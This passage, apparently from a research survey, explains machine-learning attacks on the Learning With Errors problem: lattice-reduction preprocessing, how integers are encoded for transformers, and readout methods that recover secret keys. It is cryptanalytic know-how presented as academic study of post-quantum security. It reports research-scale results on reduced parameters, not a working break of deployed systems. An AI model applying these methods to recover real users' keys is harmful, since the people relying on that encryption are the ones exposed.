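Most of the reduction happens in the first week, but small gains after that still matter. In the last week, the factor fell by only 0.02, yet the highest binary weight rose from 55 to 63. The effect was larger in PICANTE's results in dimension 350, where increasing the time per matrix from 152 to 194 CPU-hours lowered the factor from 0.33 to 0.25 and raised the highest weight from 25 to 60. These are the best results among a handful of secrets, so the exact numbers depend partly on luck.

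Reduction also makes b noisier, which should make learning harder. The attacks improve anyway, presumably because fewer sums wrap around. Like SALSA's results with restricted entries, the improvement fits the shortcut explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Why small moduli are harder

Reduction works less well when q is small. In dimension 256, VERDE's results were as follows:

| Bits in q | Reduction factor | Highest binary weight recovered |
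|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.43 | 33 |
| 18 | 0.53 | 18 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 12 |
| 14 | 0.71 | 9 |
| 12 | 0.77 | 6 |

The reason is the lattice's volume, which measures how far apart its points are. For PICANTE's matrix, the volume is the product of the diagonal entries, ωⁿqⁿ. The lattice has 2n dimensions, so the typical distance between neighbouring points grows like the 2n-th root of the volume, √(ωq). An algorithm of a given strength finds vectors longer than this by a factor that depends on the dimension but not on q. The entries of the original vectors, however, grow in proportion to q. If q quadruples, the reduced vectors only double in length, so they are half as long relative to q.

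In practice the effect is weaker than this. Shrinking q from 20 bits to 12 makes it about 250 times smaller, which should make the factor 16 times worse, but the factor can't rise much above 1, its value when there is no reduction. Reduction also acts unevenly, shrinking some coordinates while leaving others almost untouched.

The original error has size 3 whatever the modulus, so a small q leaves less room for it to grow. By the 0.09q rule, a row of multipliers can have a length of about 76,000 when q = 842,779, but only about 300 when q = 3,329. Spread over 256 samples, the typical multiplier is about 4,700 in the first case and 19 in the second, so the algorithm has far fewer combinations to choose from when q is small.

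Samples with a small modulus are harder to reduce, and deployed systems use small moduli. ML-KEM, for example, uses the 12-bit modulus q = 3,329. For their TAPAS datasets, Saxena and colleagues reduced samples in dimension 512 and reached a factor of 0.40 with a 41-bit modulus, but only 0.90 with a 12-bit modulus.

### The cost before training

Almost all of an attacker's computing goes into reduction. The totals below are the time per matrix multiplied by the number of matrices.

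| Attack | n | Bits in q | CPU-hours per matrix | Matrices | Total CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICANTE | 256 | 23 | 52 | 8,300 | 430,000 |
| PICANTE | 350 | 32 | 194 | 6,000 | 1.2 million |
| VERDE | 256 | 20 | 7.5 | 7,800 | 59,000 |
| VERDE | 512 | 41 | 840 | 4,000 | 3.4 million |
| FRESCA | 512 | 41 | 13.1 | 1,955 | 26,000 |
| FRESCA | 1,024 | 50 | 26 | 977 | 25,000 |

The matrices are independent of one another, so an attacker with enough processors can reduce them in parallel. This is how VERDE's 3.4 million CPU-hours fit into 35 days. Training took another 17.5 hours on a single graphics processor.

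FRESCA's totals are lower partly because it trained on fewer samples. In a test at n = 512, it recovered 18 secrets with one million samples and 22 with four million. However, FRESCA's attack in that dimension, which needed less computation than VERDE's, recovered secrets with weights up to 44, while VERDE's reached 63.

Bassotto and colleagues reduced the computation in other ways. Standard reduction overwrites its vectors on each pass, so they saved the shortest ones from every pass. With n = 350 and a 27-bit modulus, they matched VERDE's factor of 0.38 in 640 CPU-hours, compared with VERDE's 1.08 million. But they produced at most 560,000 samples, and many came from rotating the polynomials in Ring-LWE, which is impossible with plain LWE. They recovered binary secrets with weights up to 28, compared with 36 for VERDE.

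More recent attacks use much more data. The largest TAPAS dataset has 400 million samples for n = 256 and a 20-bit modulus, and took 40.5 million CPU-hours to produce, or about 4,600 years on one processor. Each matrix took 44 hours to reach a factor of 0.43. VERDE reported reaching the same factor in 7.5 hours, so times from different papers are only roughly comparable.

R depends only on A, so researchers can reduce one set of matrices and reuse it across many experiments, computing b for a new secret each time. Alfarano and colleagues also found that the coordinates of reduced vectors are almost uncorrelated, so they made synthetic data by drawing each coordinate at random with the same spread as in real reduced data. The synthetic datasets took about 1,000 CPU-hours in total to generate, and networks trained on them recovered secrets about as well as networks trained on real reduced samples.

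An attacker can't use this trick, because computing b for an invented a requires the secret. But it suggests that the networks benefit from the entry sizes that lattice reduction produces, since synthetic vectors with entries of the right sizes but no lattice structure seem to be enough for training.

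## How numbers enter the network

The integers in a reduced sample can be in the millions or trillions, but a transformer computes with vectors of decimal numbers. Each attack therefore needs a way to turn integers into vectors and a way to score the network's answer. Both choices affect how much the network has to learn about arithmetic modulo q from the data.

### Two digits per number

For SALSA, Wenger and colleagues wrote numbers modulo 251 in base 81, so 200 became the tokens 2 and 38 (200 = 2·81 + 38). With n = 50 and three ones in the secret, using base 81 for the inputs took 4 to 12 times fewer samples than base 7. Base 17 did no better than base 7, although it needs only two digits, like base 81, so shorter sequences alone don't explain the gain. With inputs in base 81, the base used for b made little difference.

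The later attacks used much larger moduli. With one token per integer, q = 6,139,999 would need a vocabulary of six million tokens, and the network would have to learn each one separately from a few million examples. For PICANTE, Li and colleagues kept two digits but chose a very large base, about q/8 in dimension 256. The high digit then has only eight possible values. With base 767,500, the number 3,000,000 has a high digit of 3 and a low digit of 697,500. The low digit still has too many possible values, so they grouped these into buckets of 128 and used the bucket number as the second token. Every number from 2,999,972 to 3,000,099 therefore gets the same two tokens, 3 and 5,449.

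Li and colleagues believed that this rounding did little harm, because the error in the samples already corrupts the low digits most. VERDE rounded much more coarsely. In dimension 512, each bucket held 134 million numbers, so the network received 41-bit integers with about 14 bits of precision.

They also compared bases in dimension 150 with q = 6,421, where no buckets were necessary:

| Base | Possible high digits | Secrets recovered out of 20 |
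|---|---|---|
| 81 | 80 | 1 |
| 402 | 16 | 5 |
| 803 | 8 | 9 |
| 1,071 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,606 | 4 | 5 |

A likely reason is that a high digit with six or eight values is quick to learn and already places the number within a small part of the range.

### The encoder-decoder

In dimension 256, PICANTE's encoder reads 512 tokens, turns each into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and passes them through one layer. The decoder begins with a start marker and predicts the high digit of b, then takes that digit as input and predicts the low one. It gets its information about a through cross-attention, where the query comes from the decoder's own vector and the keys and values come from the encoder's outputs. The attention scores measure how much each input position contributes to the answer, and PICANTE also uses them to recover the secret.

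The loss is the cross-entropy added up over the two tokens:

loss = -log p(correct high digit) - log p(correct bucket).

Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 2.08 for the high digit and 8.70 for the bucket. The large errors in reduced samples mostly obscure where b falls within its eighth of the range, so most of the bucket loss is unavoidable and nearly everything the network can learn is in the high digit.

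Li and colleagues considered predicting b as a quantity, but thought classification suited modular arithmetic better. The values 0 and q-1 are neighbours modulo q but as far apart as possible on an ordinary number line, so a loss based on ordinary distance would treat confusing them as a large error. Classification avoids this problem, but it treats a near miss like any other wrong answer.

The decoder has one ordinary layer and one shared layer, which it applies eight times with the same weights. For each token, a copy gate controls whether a pass transforms the vector or leaves it unchanged. SALSA had shared layers in both the encoder and the decoder. Wenger and colleagues tested SALSA's design at n = 50 with three ones in the secret. With eight passes in each of the encoder and decoder, replacing the shared layers with eight separate ones raised the number of samples needed about 14-fold,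 and removing the gate had a similar effect.

These savings depended on the number of passes in the encoder. With two encoder passes and eight decoder passes, the usual setting, sharing saved only about 20% of the samples and the gate about 70%. Widening the encoder from 1,024 to 3,040 dimensions also cut the samples needed sevenfold, while tripling the decoder's width made training less efficient.

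A gated loop seems well suited to modular reduction, since the network could subtract q once per pass and stop when the sum is in range. The tests measured only how many samples training needed, so they don't show whether the network used the loop this way. Later models without a loop did at least as well on reduced data.

### Removing the decoder

VERDE kept the encoder-decoder as its standard model, but Li and colleagues also tried a four-layer encoder-only model. They adapted it from DeBERTa, a language model that handles a token's content and relative position separately, and replaced DeBERTa's relative positional embeddings with rotary word embeddings. Rotary embeddings usually rotate a token's vector by an angle that depends on the token's position in the sequence. Here, the angle depends on the integer the token represents, which gives the network some of the circular structure of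 arithmetic modulo q.

The loss also has an added second term, the squared earth mover's distance, which measures how far the predicted probability has to move to reach the correct token. If the tokens are the numbers from 0 to 16 and the answer is 5, probability on 13 has to move eight places, but probability on 4 has to move only one. A near miss therefore adds less to the loss than a distant one.

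Li and colleagues found the two models comparable. In dimension 256 with a 12-bit modulus, the encoder-only model recovered 14 of 50 secrets and the encoder-decoder 11, but the encoder-only model took 16 to 28 epochs to recover binary secrets, compared with 4 to 7 for the encoder-decoder. In dimension 512 with a 41-bit modulus, each recovered 5 of 60 secrets, and the encoder-only model needed only 2 or 3 epochs for binary secrets, compared with 4 to 8 for the encoder-decoder. It was no faster in actual time, however. Stevens and colleagues later found that the encoder-only DeBERTa model processed 83 samples per second and the encoder-decoder 200, so its epochs took 2.4 times as long.

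### Numbers as points on a circle

For FRESCA, Stevens and colleagues used a plain encoder and replaced the tokens with an angular embedding. An integer a becomes a point on a circle of radius 1:

a → (sin(2πa/q), cos(2πa/q)).

With q = 17, the number 12 becomes (-0.96, -0.27), and 16 is as close to 0 as 1 is. A learned matrix then maps the two coordinates to a vector of 512 numbers. The same matrix works for every integer, so the network does not have to learn a separate vector for each value, and the embedding needs no buckets.

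The vectors pass through four encoder layers. Max-pooling then keeps the largest value across all positions for each of the 512 dimensions. A second learned matrix turns the result into a point in the plane, and the loss is the distance from that point to the one that represents b. If b = 5, the loss is 0.37 for an output at the point for 4 and 1.99 for an output at the point for 13.

The output can lie off the circle, which matters when the samples are noisy. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of q/4 and the loss is the squared distance. The best possible output then points in the direction of a·s but lies only 0.29 from the centre. Its average loss is 0.92, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs the centre, so a network can find the right direction for every sample while its loss falls only slightly.

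The angular embedding supplies the first step of the rotation method that networks learned for adding two numbers. The network still has to find the right coordinates and combine their angles. For plain modular addition, Kikuchi and colleagues added a second circle for their larger modulus, so each number entered as four values.

The new encoding also halves the input length. In dimension 512, the network reads 512 tokens instead of 1,024, so attention makes a quarter as many comparisons. Stevens and colleagues compared four models at this dimension with a 41-bit modulus. Each trained for 72 hours on one graphics processor, except DeBERTa, which used four.

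| Model | Samples per second | Highest binary weight | Highest ternary weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 200 | 63 | 58 |
| Encoder-only, DeBERTa | 83 | 63 | 60 |
| Encoder-only, two tokens per number | 256 | 63 | 66 |
| Encoder-only, angular | 610 | 66 | 66 |

The two models differ little in the highest weights they recover, but more in how often they recover binary secrets. On the same data, with weights from 57 to 67, the angular model recovered 16 binary secrets and the two-token model recovered 2. Both models recovered three ternary secrets, at the same weights. The angular model processed samples faster but took about twice as long to recover these ternary secrets. For binary secrets of weight 59, it took 37 hours on average, compared with 20 for the two-token model, although its average includes one more secret.

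The angular model also tolerated slightly more wrap-around. It recovered a secret for which 56% of the training samples did not wrap, while the two-token model needed at least 63%. If the circular representation had let the network do modular arithmetic in general, this share should have mattered much less.

Making the network larger hardly helped. Models with between 1.3 million and 27.2 million parameters all recovered 22 to 25 of 100 test secrets. Each recovered one secret of weight 65, which took the smallest model 18.9 hours and the largest 30.3 hours. PICANTE's larger models hadn't improved on its standard one either. So width helped on SALSA's unreduced data but not on reduced data, which suggests that a fairly simple rule is enough for reduced samples. That would be consistent with the models learning a shortcut, although a small network can also learn a modular algorithm, as the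 work on adding two numbers showed.

The angular model's greater efficiency made higher dimensions feasible. It recovered binary secrets with weights up to 9 at n = 768 and up to 13 at n = 1,024, while the encoder-decoder, with the same computing budget, recovered no secrets above n = 512.

### Pre-training on other secrets

Stevens and colleagues also tested whether pre-training a network on other secrets would help it recover a new one. They reduced a separate set of samples to get four million vectors and computed b for each vector with each of 150 known secrets, which gave 600 million examples. Each example included an extra token that identified its secret. Pre-training took three days on eight graphics processors. To attack an unknown secret, they added a new token with a random embedding, kept all the other weights, and trained on the new samples.

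Among secrets that every version of the model recovered, 80,000 steps of pre-training cut the average number of samples needed from 1.7 million to 409,000. Continuing to 240,000 or 440,000 steps did not reduce it further, and pre-training generally made recovery slower.

That average leaves out the secrets that only some versions recovered. The full results, for 160 binary secrets with weights from 30 to 45, are more mixed:

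| Training samples | No pre-training | 80,000 steps | 240,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 million | 22 | 11 | 12 |

Pre-training helped a great deal when data were scarce, but with four million samples it roughly halved the number of secrets recovered, possibly because the pre-trained weights had specialised in the 150 earlier secrets and were hard to adapt to new ones. Stevens and colleagues suggested that the model may have been too small to benefit, and that pre-training data should come from more than one original set of samples. They also proposed using synthetic vectors that imitate reduced ones, which would remove the need to reduce a second dataset.

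### Telling coordinates apart

The order of the inputs doesn't matter in plain modular addition, and Kikuchi and colleagues left out positional embeddings. Order does matter in LWE, but attention and max-pooling are insensitive to it. Without positional information, an encoder-only network would give the same answer for (12, 5, 9, 3) and (5, 12, 3, 9), even though their sums under the secret s = (1, 0, 1, 0) are 21 and 8.

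From PICANTE onwards, each coordinate of a always occupies the same place in the sequence. With two tokens per number, the first coordinate is at positions 1 and 2, the second at positions 3 and 4, and so on, with the high digits always at odd positions. With angular embeddings, coordinate i is simply at position i. (SALSA wrote small numbers with fewer digits and put a separator between coordinates, so their order was fixed but their exact positions were not.)

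The network can tell coordinates apart only by these positions, so it has to link what it learns about the secret to them. In the encoder-decoder, cross-attention scores show directly which positions matter, but encoder-only models have no cross-attention. Saxena and Lauter note in *How do Small Transformer Models Learn Hard Math Tasks?* that the move to encoder-only models made it harder to see how they recover the secret, so they examine the embeddings as well as the layers.

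## Reading the secret from the trained model

A trained network predicts b from a but never outputs the secret s. After each epoch, the attacker uses a procedure called a readout to guess s from the network's predictions or internal values, then tests the guess. If the guess is wrong, training continues.

### Testing a guess

The attacker tests a guess s′ by computing the residuals, b - a·s′ modulo q, on the original samples. With q = 251 and errors of size 3, the residuals have a standard deviation of about 3 if the guess is right and about 72.5 if it is wrong, which is the value for uniform numbers (251/√12).

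A guess with a single wrong coordinate fails the test. In the example with q = 17 and s = (1, 0, 1, 0), the guess (1, 1, 1, 0) leaves residuals of -4 and 8 instead of 1 and -1. The wrong guess adds the second entry of a to every sum, and because that entry is uniform, the residuals become uniform too. A guess with 127 of 128 coordinates right therefore looks no better than a random one, so an attacker who tries variations on a wrong guess can't tell from the test which are closer to the secret.

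For PICANTE, Li and colleagues checked that the 4n original samples are enough to tell the right secret from a wrong one. In dimension 80 with q = 113, there are 320 samples. With 99.999% confidence, the measured standard deviation lies between 2.58 and 3.72 for the right secret and between 28.1 and 40.5 for a wrong one. In dimension 256, it is about 3 for the right secret and about 1.8 million for a wrong one. An attacker can therefore test thousands of guesses with almost no risk of accepting a wrong one.

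### One large entry

In direct recovery, the simplest method, the attacker queries the model with inputs that have a single large entry K. The correct output is near K if the secret has a 1 in that position and near 0 otherwise. After n queries, the attacker has one prediction per coordinate and needs a threshold to turn the predictions into bits.

In the example with K = 9, suppose the network outputs 8, 1, 10 and 0. The mean is 4.75, and setting the coordinates above it to 1 gives (1, 0, 1, 0). Wenger and colleagues also tried two other rules. One applies a softmax, which exaggerates the differences, before taking the mean. The other compares each prediction with the most common one, which should be the output for a zero bit when the secret is sparse. For each of the three rules, they made one guess with the 1s above the threshold and another with the 1s below it, which gave six guesses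 for each K. They used ten values of K after every epoch, five fixed and five random.

Direct recovery relies on the network predicting correctly for vectors unlike any it trained on. With n = 30 and q = 251, about one uniform vector in nine contains a zero, while a direct query contains 29 of them. For PICANTE, Li and colleagues hoped reduction would help, because vectors with mostly small entries are somewhat closer to these queries. They also summed the predictions over all values of K and set the h highest-scoring coordinates to 1. Direct recovery still got worse as the dimension grew. At n = 256 and above, it was never the first method to find a secret, and VERDE dropped it.

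### Shifting one coordinate

The distinguisher starts from an ordinary vector and changes only one entry. It puts into practice the argument that anyone who can tell LWE samples from random pairs can find the secret one coordinate at a time.

In SALSA's version, the attacker adds random numbers to coordinate i of a batch of samples and measures how often the network's prediction stays within 0.1q of the original b. If the secret has a 0 at coordinate i, this rate should match the network's usual accuracy. If it has a 1, the rate should fall to the 20% expected from guessing, which the attacker estimates by running the network on random pairs. The threshold is halfway between these two rates.

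Wenger and colleagues ran this test only when accuracy exceeded 30%, with at most 50 samples per coordinate. At 30% accuracy with 50 samples, the expected counts are 15 for a zero bit and 10 for a one bit, and chance typically changes the difference between them by about four. So the method will misjudge many coordinates unless the network's accuracy is well above 30%.

PICANTE largely removes this requirement by comparing the network's prediction for the shifted vector with its prediction for the unshifted vector, rather than with b. The table shows why this matters, using the example a = (3, 8, 4, 14), for which b = 6 and the exact sum is 7. Each coordinate is shifted by 8 in turn, and a perfect network is compared with one whose answers are always 5 too high. Changes and distances are measured the shorter way around the clock.

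| Shifted coordinate | New vector | Perfect network: 7 becomes | Change | Biased network: 12 becomes | Change | Biased network's distance from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (11, 8, 4, 14) | 15 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | (3, 16, 4, 14) | 7 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | (3, 8, 12, 14) | 15 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | (3, 8, 4, 5) | 7 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 |

Both networks reveal the secret through how their predictions change when a coordinate is shifted, even though the biased network never gives a correct answer. Comparing the biased network's predictions with b would be misleading, because they are further from b after shifting coordinates 2 and 4 than after shifting 1 and 3.

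The new version also needs no LWE samples, since the attacker can make up the vectors a. It takes half as many queries because it uses the same unshifted prediction for all n coordinates. It still takes more queries than any of PICANTE's other readouts, about 200n per epoch compared with 15n for direct recovery. All of PICANTE's readouts together took less than 10% of the time spent on training and recovery.

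### Why the choice of test vectors matters

PICANTE ran the distinguisher on vectors with uniform entries, but the network had trained on reduced ones. For VERDE, Li and colleagues instead ran it on 128 reduced vectors held out from training. They tested each coordinate by adding a random K between 0.3q and 0.7q to it in each vector and summing the 128 absolute changes in the prediction. Shifts in this range move the answer far around the circle, and a shift of q/2 would move it to the opposite side. They then set the h coordinates with the largest sums to 1 in their guess of the secret.

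They tested the change on 25 secrets in dimension 256, using data reduced by PICANTE's method and counting only the version that succeeded first on each secret. They recovered four secrets with reduced vectors and one with random vectors. These numbers are small, but a plausible explanation is that shifting a coordinate of a reduced vector creates one unusual entry, while most entries in a random vector are unusual.

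Reduced vectors also typically give smaller sums. With 30 ones in the secret and uniform entries between -q/2 and q/2, the ordinary sum has a standard deviation of about 1.6q, so it usually wraps around. At PICANTE's reduction factor of 0.33, the standard deviation is about 0.5q. A network that computed a·s modulo q for any a would work equally well on both kinds of vector. Reduced vectors work better, which suggests that the network learned a rule that holds mainly on data like its training data.

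The distinguisher requires only that changing a relevant coordinate moves the prediction more, on average, than changing an irrelevant one. The prediction need not move by the right amount, so a network could pass this test by using the relevant coordinates in almost any way, including adding them as ordinary numbers.

The method fails when random variation in the predictions hides the effect of a relevant coordinate, or when the network has learned only some of the relevant coordinates. Using more test vectors reduces the random variation. Alfarano and colleagues used 1,000 reduced samples.

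### Recovery before accuracy

SALSA used direct recovery and the first version of the distinguisher. In Wenger and colleagues' curves for secrets of weight 3, the loss falls briefly, plateaus and then drops. Accuracy then rises sharply, and SALSA usually recovers the secret within an epoch or two.

For q = 251, a network that gives every value of b equal probability has a loss of 5.53. Even a network that computed a·s exactly would have a loss of at least about 2.52, because it could not predict the error. SALSA recovers secrets before the loss settles at a low level.

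The plateau fits the argument about gradients and parity, since training gets very little signal until the network starts to combine the right coordinates.

The secret can be recovered early, before the network has learned to combine the coordinates correctly to predict b for each new vector. A readout only requires the network to react more strongly to the h coordinates where s is nonzero than to the rest, and averaging over many queries can bring out a small difference.

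Some of SALSA's recoveries were as follows:

| n | Weight | Samples (millions) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 4 | 15.0 | 12.9 |
| 50 | 3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 4 | 53.4 | 49.9 |
| 90 | 3 | 16.0 | 43.4 |
| 110 | 3 | 17.6 | 68.8 |
| 128 | 3 | 5.0 | 46.0 |

One more nonzero bit in the secret multiplied the number of samples by 7.5 at n = 30 and by almost 11 at n = 50. Wenger and colleagues did not recover secrets of weight 4 at n = 70 or above. They wrote that the number of samples stays stable as the dimension grows, but it rose almost ninefold between n = 30 and n = 110 before falling at n = 128. They also used a larger network above n = 90, so the figures don't isolate the effect of dimension.

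Larger errors slowed recovery but did not prevent it. At n = 50 and weight 3, SALSA succeeded in every test with errors of size up to 24, almost a tenth of q, though it needed more samples. It also succeeded with errors of about √n in dimensions 30 to 90.

For runs that failed, Wenger and colleagues often reported the share of secret bits guessed correctly. This can make failures look like near misses. At n = 50 and weight 3, guessing that every bit is 0 gets 94% right, the same score as in two of the failed tests with different moduli.

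Direct recovery found the secret first in 55% of successful SALSA runs, the distinguisher in 18%, and both in the same epoch in 27%. The paper's appendix gives 80%, 20% and 30%, which agrees after rounding if the 80% includes ties. Direct recovery had an advantage because it ran after every epoch, while the distinguisher ran only after accuracy passed 30%. The shares are therefore weak evidence of which method extracts more from the same network.

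### Finding the signs

For a ternary secret, the distinguisher finds which coordinates are nonzero but not whether they are 1 or -1. Testing every combination of signs for h nonzero coordinates would take 2ʰ guesses, or nearly 17 million for h = 24. For VERDE, Li and colleagues introduced a two-bit distinguisher that compares the nonzero coordinates in pairs, of which there are only 276 when h = 24.

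If two coordinates of the secret s are equal, swapping the corresponding entries of a leaves a·s unchanged. For example, the first and third coordinates of the secret (1, -1, 1, 0) are equal. With the vector (3, 8, 4, 14) from before, a·s is 3 - 8 + 4 = -1, which is 16 modulo 17, and swapping the 3 and the 4 gives the same result.

| Swapped coordinates | New vector | Correct answer | Change from 16 |
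|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | (4, 8, 3, 14) | 16 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (8, 3, 4, 14) | 9 | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | (3, 4, 8, 14) | 7 | 8 |

So coordinates 1 and 3 have the same sign, and coordinate 2 has the opposite sign. This leaves two guesses, (1, -1, 1, 0) and (-1, 1, -1, 0), and the residual test shows which is right.

Swapping two entries has little effect if they are close, so the attacker has to average over many vectors. The attacker can instead add a number c to one entry and subtract it from the other, which also leaves the sum unchanged if the secret coordinates are equal. Stevens and colleagues describe a third form, which adds the same K to either one coordinate or the other and compares the two predictions. In the last two versions, opposite signs make the predictions differ by 2c or 2K. A shift of q/2 is ideal for finding nonzero coordinates but useless here, because doubling it gives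 q, which is 0 modulo q. A shift of about q/4 gives the largest difference.

The signs of a ternary secret's nonzero coordinates are harder to recover than their positions. In dimension 256 with a 20-bit modulus, Li and colleagues tried 90 ternary secrets with weights from 5 to 25. They found the positions for 32 secrets and the complete secret for 26. At weight 5, they recovered the signs in the same epoch as the positions. At weight 22, they found the positions for two secrets in epochs 2 and 5, but recovered the complete secrets only in epochs 8 and 22.

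For Gaussian secrets, Li and colleagues recovered only the positions, and they used the true secret to confirm them. An attacker can't run the residual test without the values, and trying all plausible values would take about 12ʰ guesses. As future work, Li and colleagues proposed using the two-bit distinguisher to sort the coordinates into up to 18 groups of equal value. The largest groups would probably be 1 and -1, the next largest 2 and -2, and so on, which leaves about 512 assignments to test. An attacker who knows the positions could instead solve a much smaller lattice problem in h dimensions.

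### Reading the attention weights

The readouts so far treat the network as a black box. PICANTE's cross-attention method looks inside it instead, at the weights with which each attention head in the decoder reads the encoder's output:

weights = softmax((W_Q D)(W_K E)ᵀ).

Here D is the decoder's vector, E contains the encoder's outputs, and W_Q and W_K are the learned matrices that produce the query and the keys.

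Li and colleagues ran the trained network on 10,000 reduced vectors and added up the weights from all four heads in the first decoder layer, which gave 2n totals. They kept only the totals for the odd positions, which hold the high digits, and set the h coordinates with the largest totals to 1.

Suppose the secret is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the eight totals, scaled to sum to one, are 0.30, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.33, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05. The totals at the odd positions are 0.30, 0.05, 0.33 and 0.06. With h = 2, the two largest of these are taken as the ones, so the guess is (1, 0, 1, 0).

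A coordinate where the secret is 0 has no effect on b, so attending to it adds only irrelevant information. A coordinate where the secret is 1 contributes its full value, so training should increase the attention it gets. The method assumes that this happens in the first decoder layer and that the encoder's output at each position still mostly represents the coordinate that was input there. It needs 10,000 vectors at any dimension, while the distinguisher needs about 70,000 queries at n = 350.

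The table shows how often each method was among the first to recover a secret. If two methods succeeded in the same epoch, both count. The last column shows how often combining the methods' scores recovered a secret that no single method had found yet.

| n | Secrets recovered | Distinguisher | Cross-attention | Direct | Combination only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 150 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
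| 200 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 256 | 16 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 300 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 350 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 69 | 33 | 30 | 11 | 16 |

Overall, cross-attention was first or tied for first in 43% of recoveries, the distinguisher in 48%, direct recovery in 16% and combinations in 23%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because of ties. In dimensions 256 and 300, cross-attention was ahead of the distinguisher by 16 recoveries to 9.

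VERDE still dropped the cross-attention method. Li and colleagues found that the distinguisher consistently did better on VERDE's data, and encoder-only models have no cross-attention to read. The change in test vectors may explain part of the reversal from PICANTE, which used reduced vectors for cross-attention but random ones for the distinguisher. VERDE used reduced vectors for the distinguisher too.

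### What attention weights can establish

The trained weights clearly carried information about the secret. In dimension 256, they revealed two secrets of Hamming weight 31, each from about 2¹³³ possibilities, far too many for chance to explain the result. The residual test confirms each guess without relying on any interpretation of attention.

The attention weights are less informative about how the network computes b. A head multiplies each weight by a value vector before adding the results, so a weight of 0.6 on a value of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.2 on a value of length 1. The encoder also mixes information between positions before the decoder reads its output, so a network could collect several relevant coordinates at one position and attend only to that position. The other positions would then have low weights even though the network used their contents. A low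 weight is therefore weak evidence that a coordinate doesn't matter.

Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't directly distinguish 1 from -1 in a ternary secret. They can't distinguish a modular algorithm from a shortcut either, because both have to read the same coordinates.

Showing that the network relies on particular weights would require a causal intervention, such as setting the attention to one coordinate to zero and checking whether the predictions change. The distinguisher intervenes on the input instead, so it can show that the output depends on a coordinate, but not how the network produces that dependence. In encoder-only models, researchers have looked for evidence of how this happens by examining the positional embeddings and using probes.

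### Using an imperfect ranking

Direct recovery, the distinguisher and cross-attention each give every coordinate a score, so an attacker can combine the scores. For PICANTE, Li and colleagues either replaced the scores with ranks or rescaled them from 0 to 1. They then took the sum or the highest value for each coordinate, trying every subset of the methods. This requires no further queries. It helped most in dimension 350, where five of the eight recoveries required combined scores, probably because each method had identified a different part of the secret.

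A ranking that is only partly right can also make the problem smaller. For VERDE, Li and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked coordinates, assuming they were zeros, and trained a new network on the rest. In dimension 256 with a 14-bit modulus, this step recovered one of ten binary secrets of weight 10 that VERDE had failed to recover. If a removed coordinate is actually a 1, the new attempt fails.

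They proposed a safer procedure for the highest-ranked coordinates of a binary secret, which are probably ones. For each chosen coordinate i, the attacker changes the sign of aᵢ and subtracts the original aᵢ from b, which gives a valid sample for a secret with that bit flipped. In the example, flipping coordinate 1 turns a = (3, 8, 4, 14) and b = 6 into a = (-3, 8, 4, 14) and b = 3. The new secret is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the error is still -1. If more than half of the chosen bits are ones, the new secret has a lower weight and is probably easier to recover, so a few wrong choices do no serious harm.

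Alfarano and colleagues instead use the ranking to guide a search. Their distinguisher ranks only the coordinates that lattice reduction leaves large. After each epoch, they use the ranking to generate 15,000 guesses for these coordinates, fill in the others by regression, and test each complete guess. In dimension 256 with a 20-bit modulus, 34 coordinates stay large, and the method recovered secrets with up to eight ones in those positions. There are 18 million ways to place eight ones in 34 positions, so the ranking eliminates most of the search.

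The number of guesses needed is also a finer measure of how much the network has learned than success or failure. For one secret of weight 70 in this setting, Alfarano and colleagues fitted a power law relating the number of guesses to the total amount of training, counting repeated examples. By their fit, recovering the secret takes roughly 460,000 guesses after one pass over 400 million different examples, but only about 16,000 after two passes over 200 million, which is the same number of training steps. Making the network larger didn't reduce the number of guesses.

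## Samples that never wrap around the modulus

The attacks work better when lattice reduction runs longer, presumably because smaller entries cause fewer wrap-arounds. Li and colleagues tested this explanation for VERDE by counting the wrap-arounds.

The NoMod share is the percentage of training samples in which x = a·s - b lies between -q/2 and q/2. The other numbers are written in that range, but x is not reduced modulo q. If the sum that produced b stayed in the range, x is the error with its sign reversed. Otherwise, x differs from that value by a multiple of q.

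In the example with q = 17 and s = (1, 0, 1, 0), the first sample has a = (-5, 5, -8, 3) and b = 5. Its x = a·s - b = -13 - 5 = -18 is outside ±8.5, so the sample wrapped. The second has a = (3, 8, 4, -3) and b = 6, so x = 7 - 6 = 1 and it did not wrap. The pair's NoMod share is therefore 50%. The three shorter vectors made by hand from these samples give x = 0, 1 and -5, all within ±8.5, so their NoMod share is 100%.

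Computing the share requires the secret, so researchers can use it to study the attack, but an attacker can't use it.

### A threshold at 67%

Li and colleagues ran 210 experiments with n = 256 and a 20-bit modulus. The networks recovered secrets when the NoMod share was above about 67% and failed when it was lower.

The share of samples that never wrap depends on the secret and the training vectors, not on the network's random starting weights. That would explain why every attempt to recover some secrets fails. With a 12-bit modulus, training five networks per secret instead of one raised the number of secrets recovered from 8 to 13 out of 40. Li and colleagues found that extra runs seem to help only when the share is close to the threshold.

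The threshold also led to a way to retry failed attacks. Lattice reduction shrinks some coordinates of a much more than others, so the share depends on where the secret's ones are. After a failure, the attacker can return to the original samples, shuffle the coordinates of every a in the same way, and run the reduction again. Shuffling leaves b unchanged but reorders the secret. For instance, swapping the first two entries of every a turns the secret (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1, 0). If the new attack succeeds, the attacker undoes the shuffle to recover the original secret.

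Li and colleagues tried one shuffle on each of 30 secrets with weights of 6 to 8, using n = 256 and a 14-bit modulus. The share of samples that never wrap rose from 49% to 75% for one secret and fell from 76% to 52% for another. Six secrets rose above 67% and six fell below it, as one would expect from a random redraw. Some secrets that had resisted the first attack became recoverable. The attacker has to run a complete new reduction for each shuffle, without knowing whether the share has improved.

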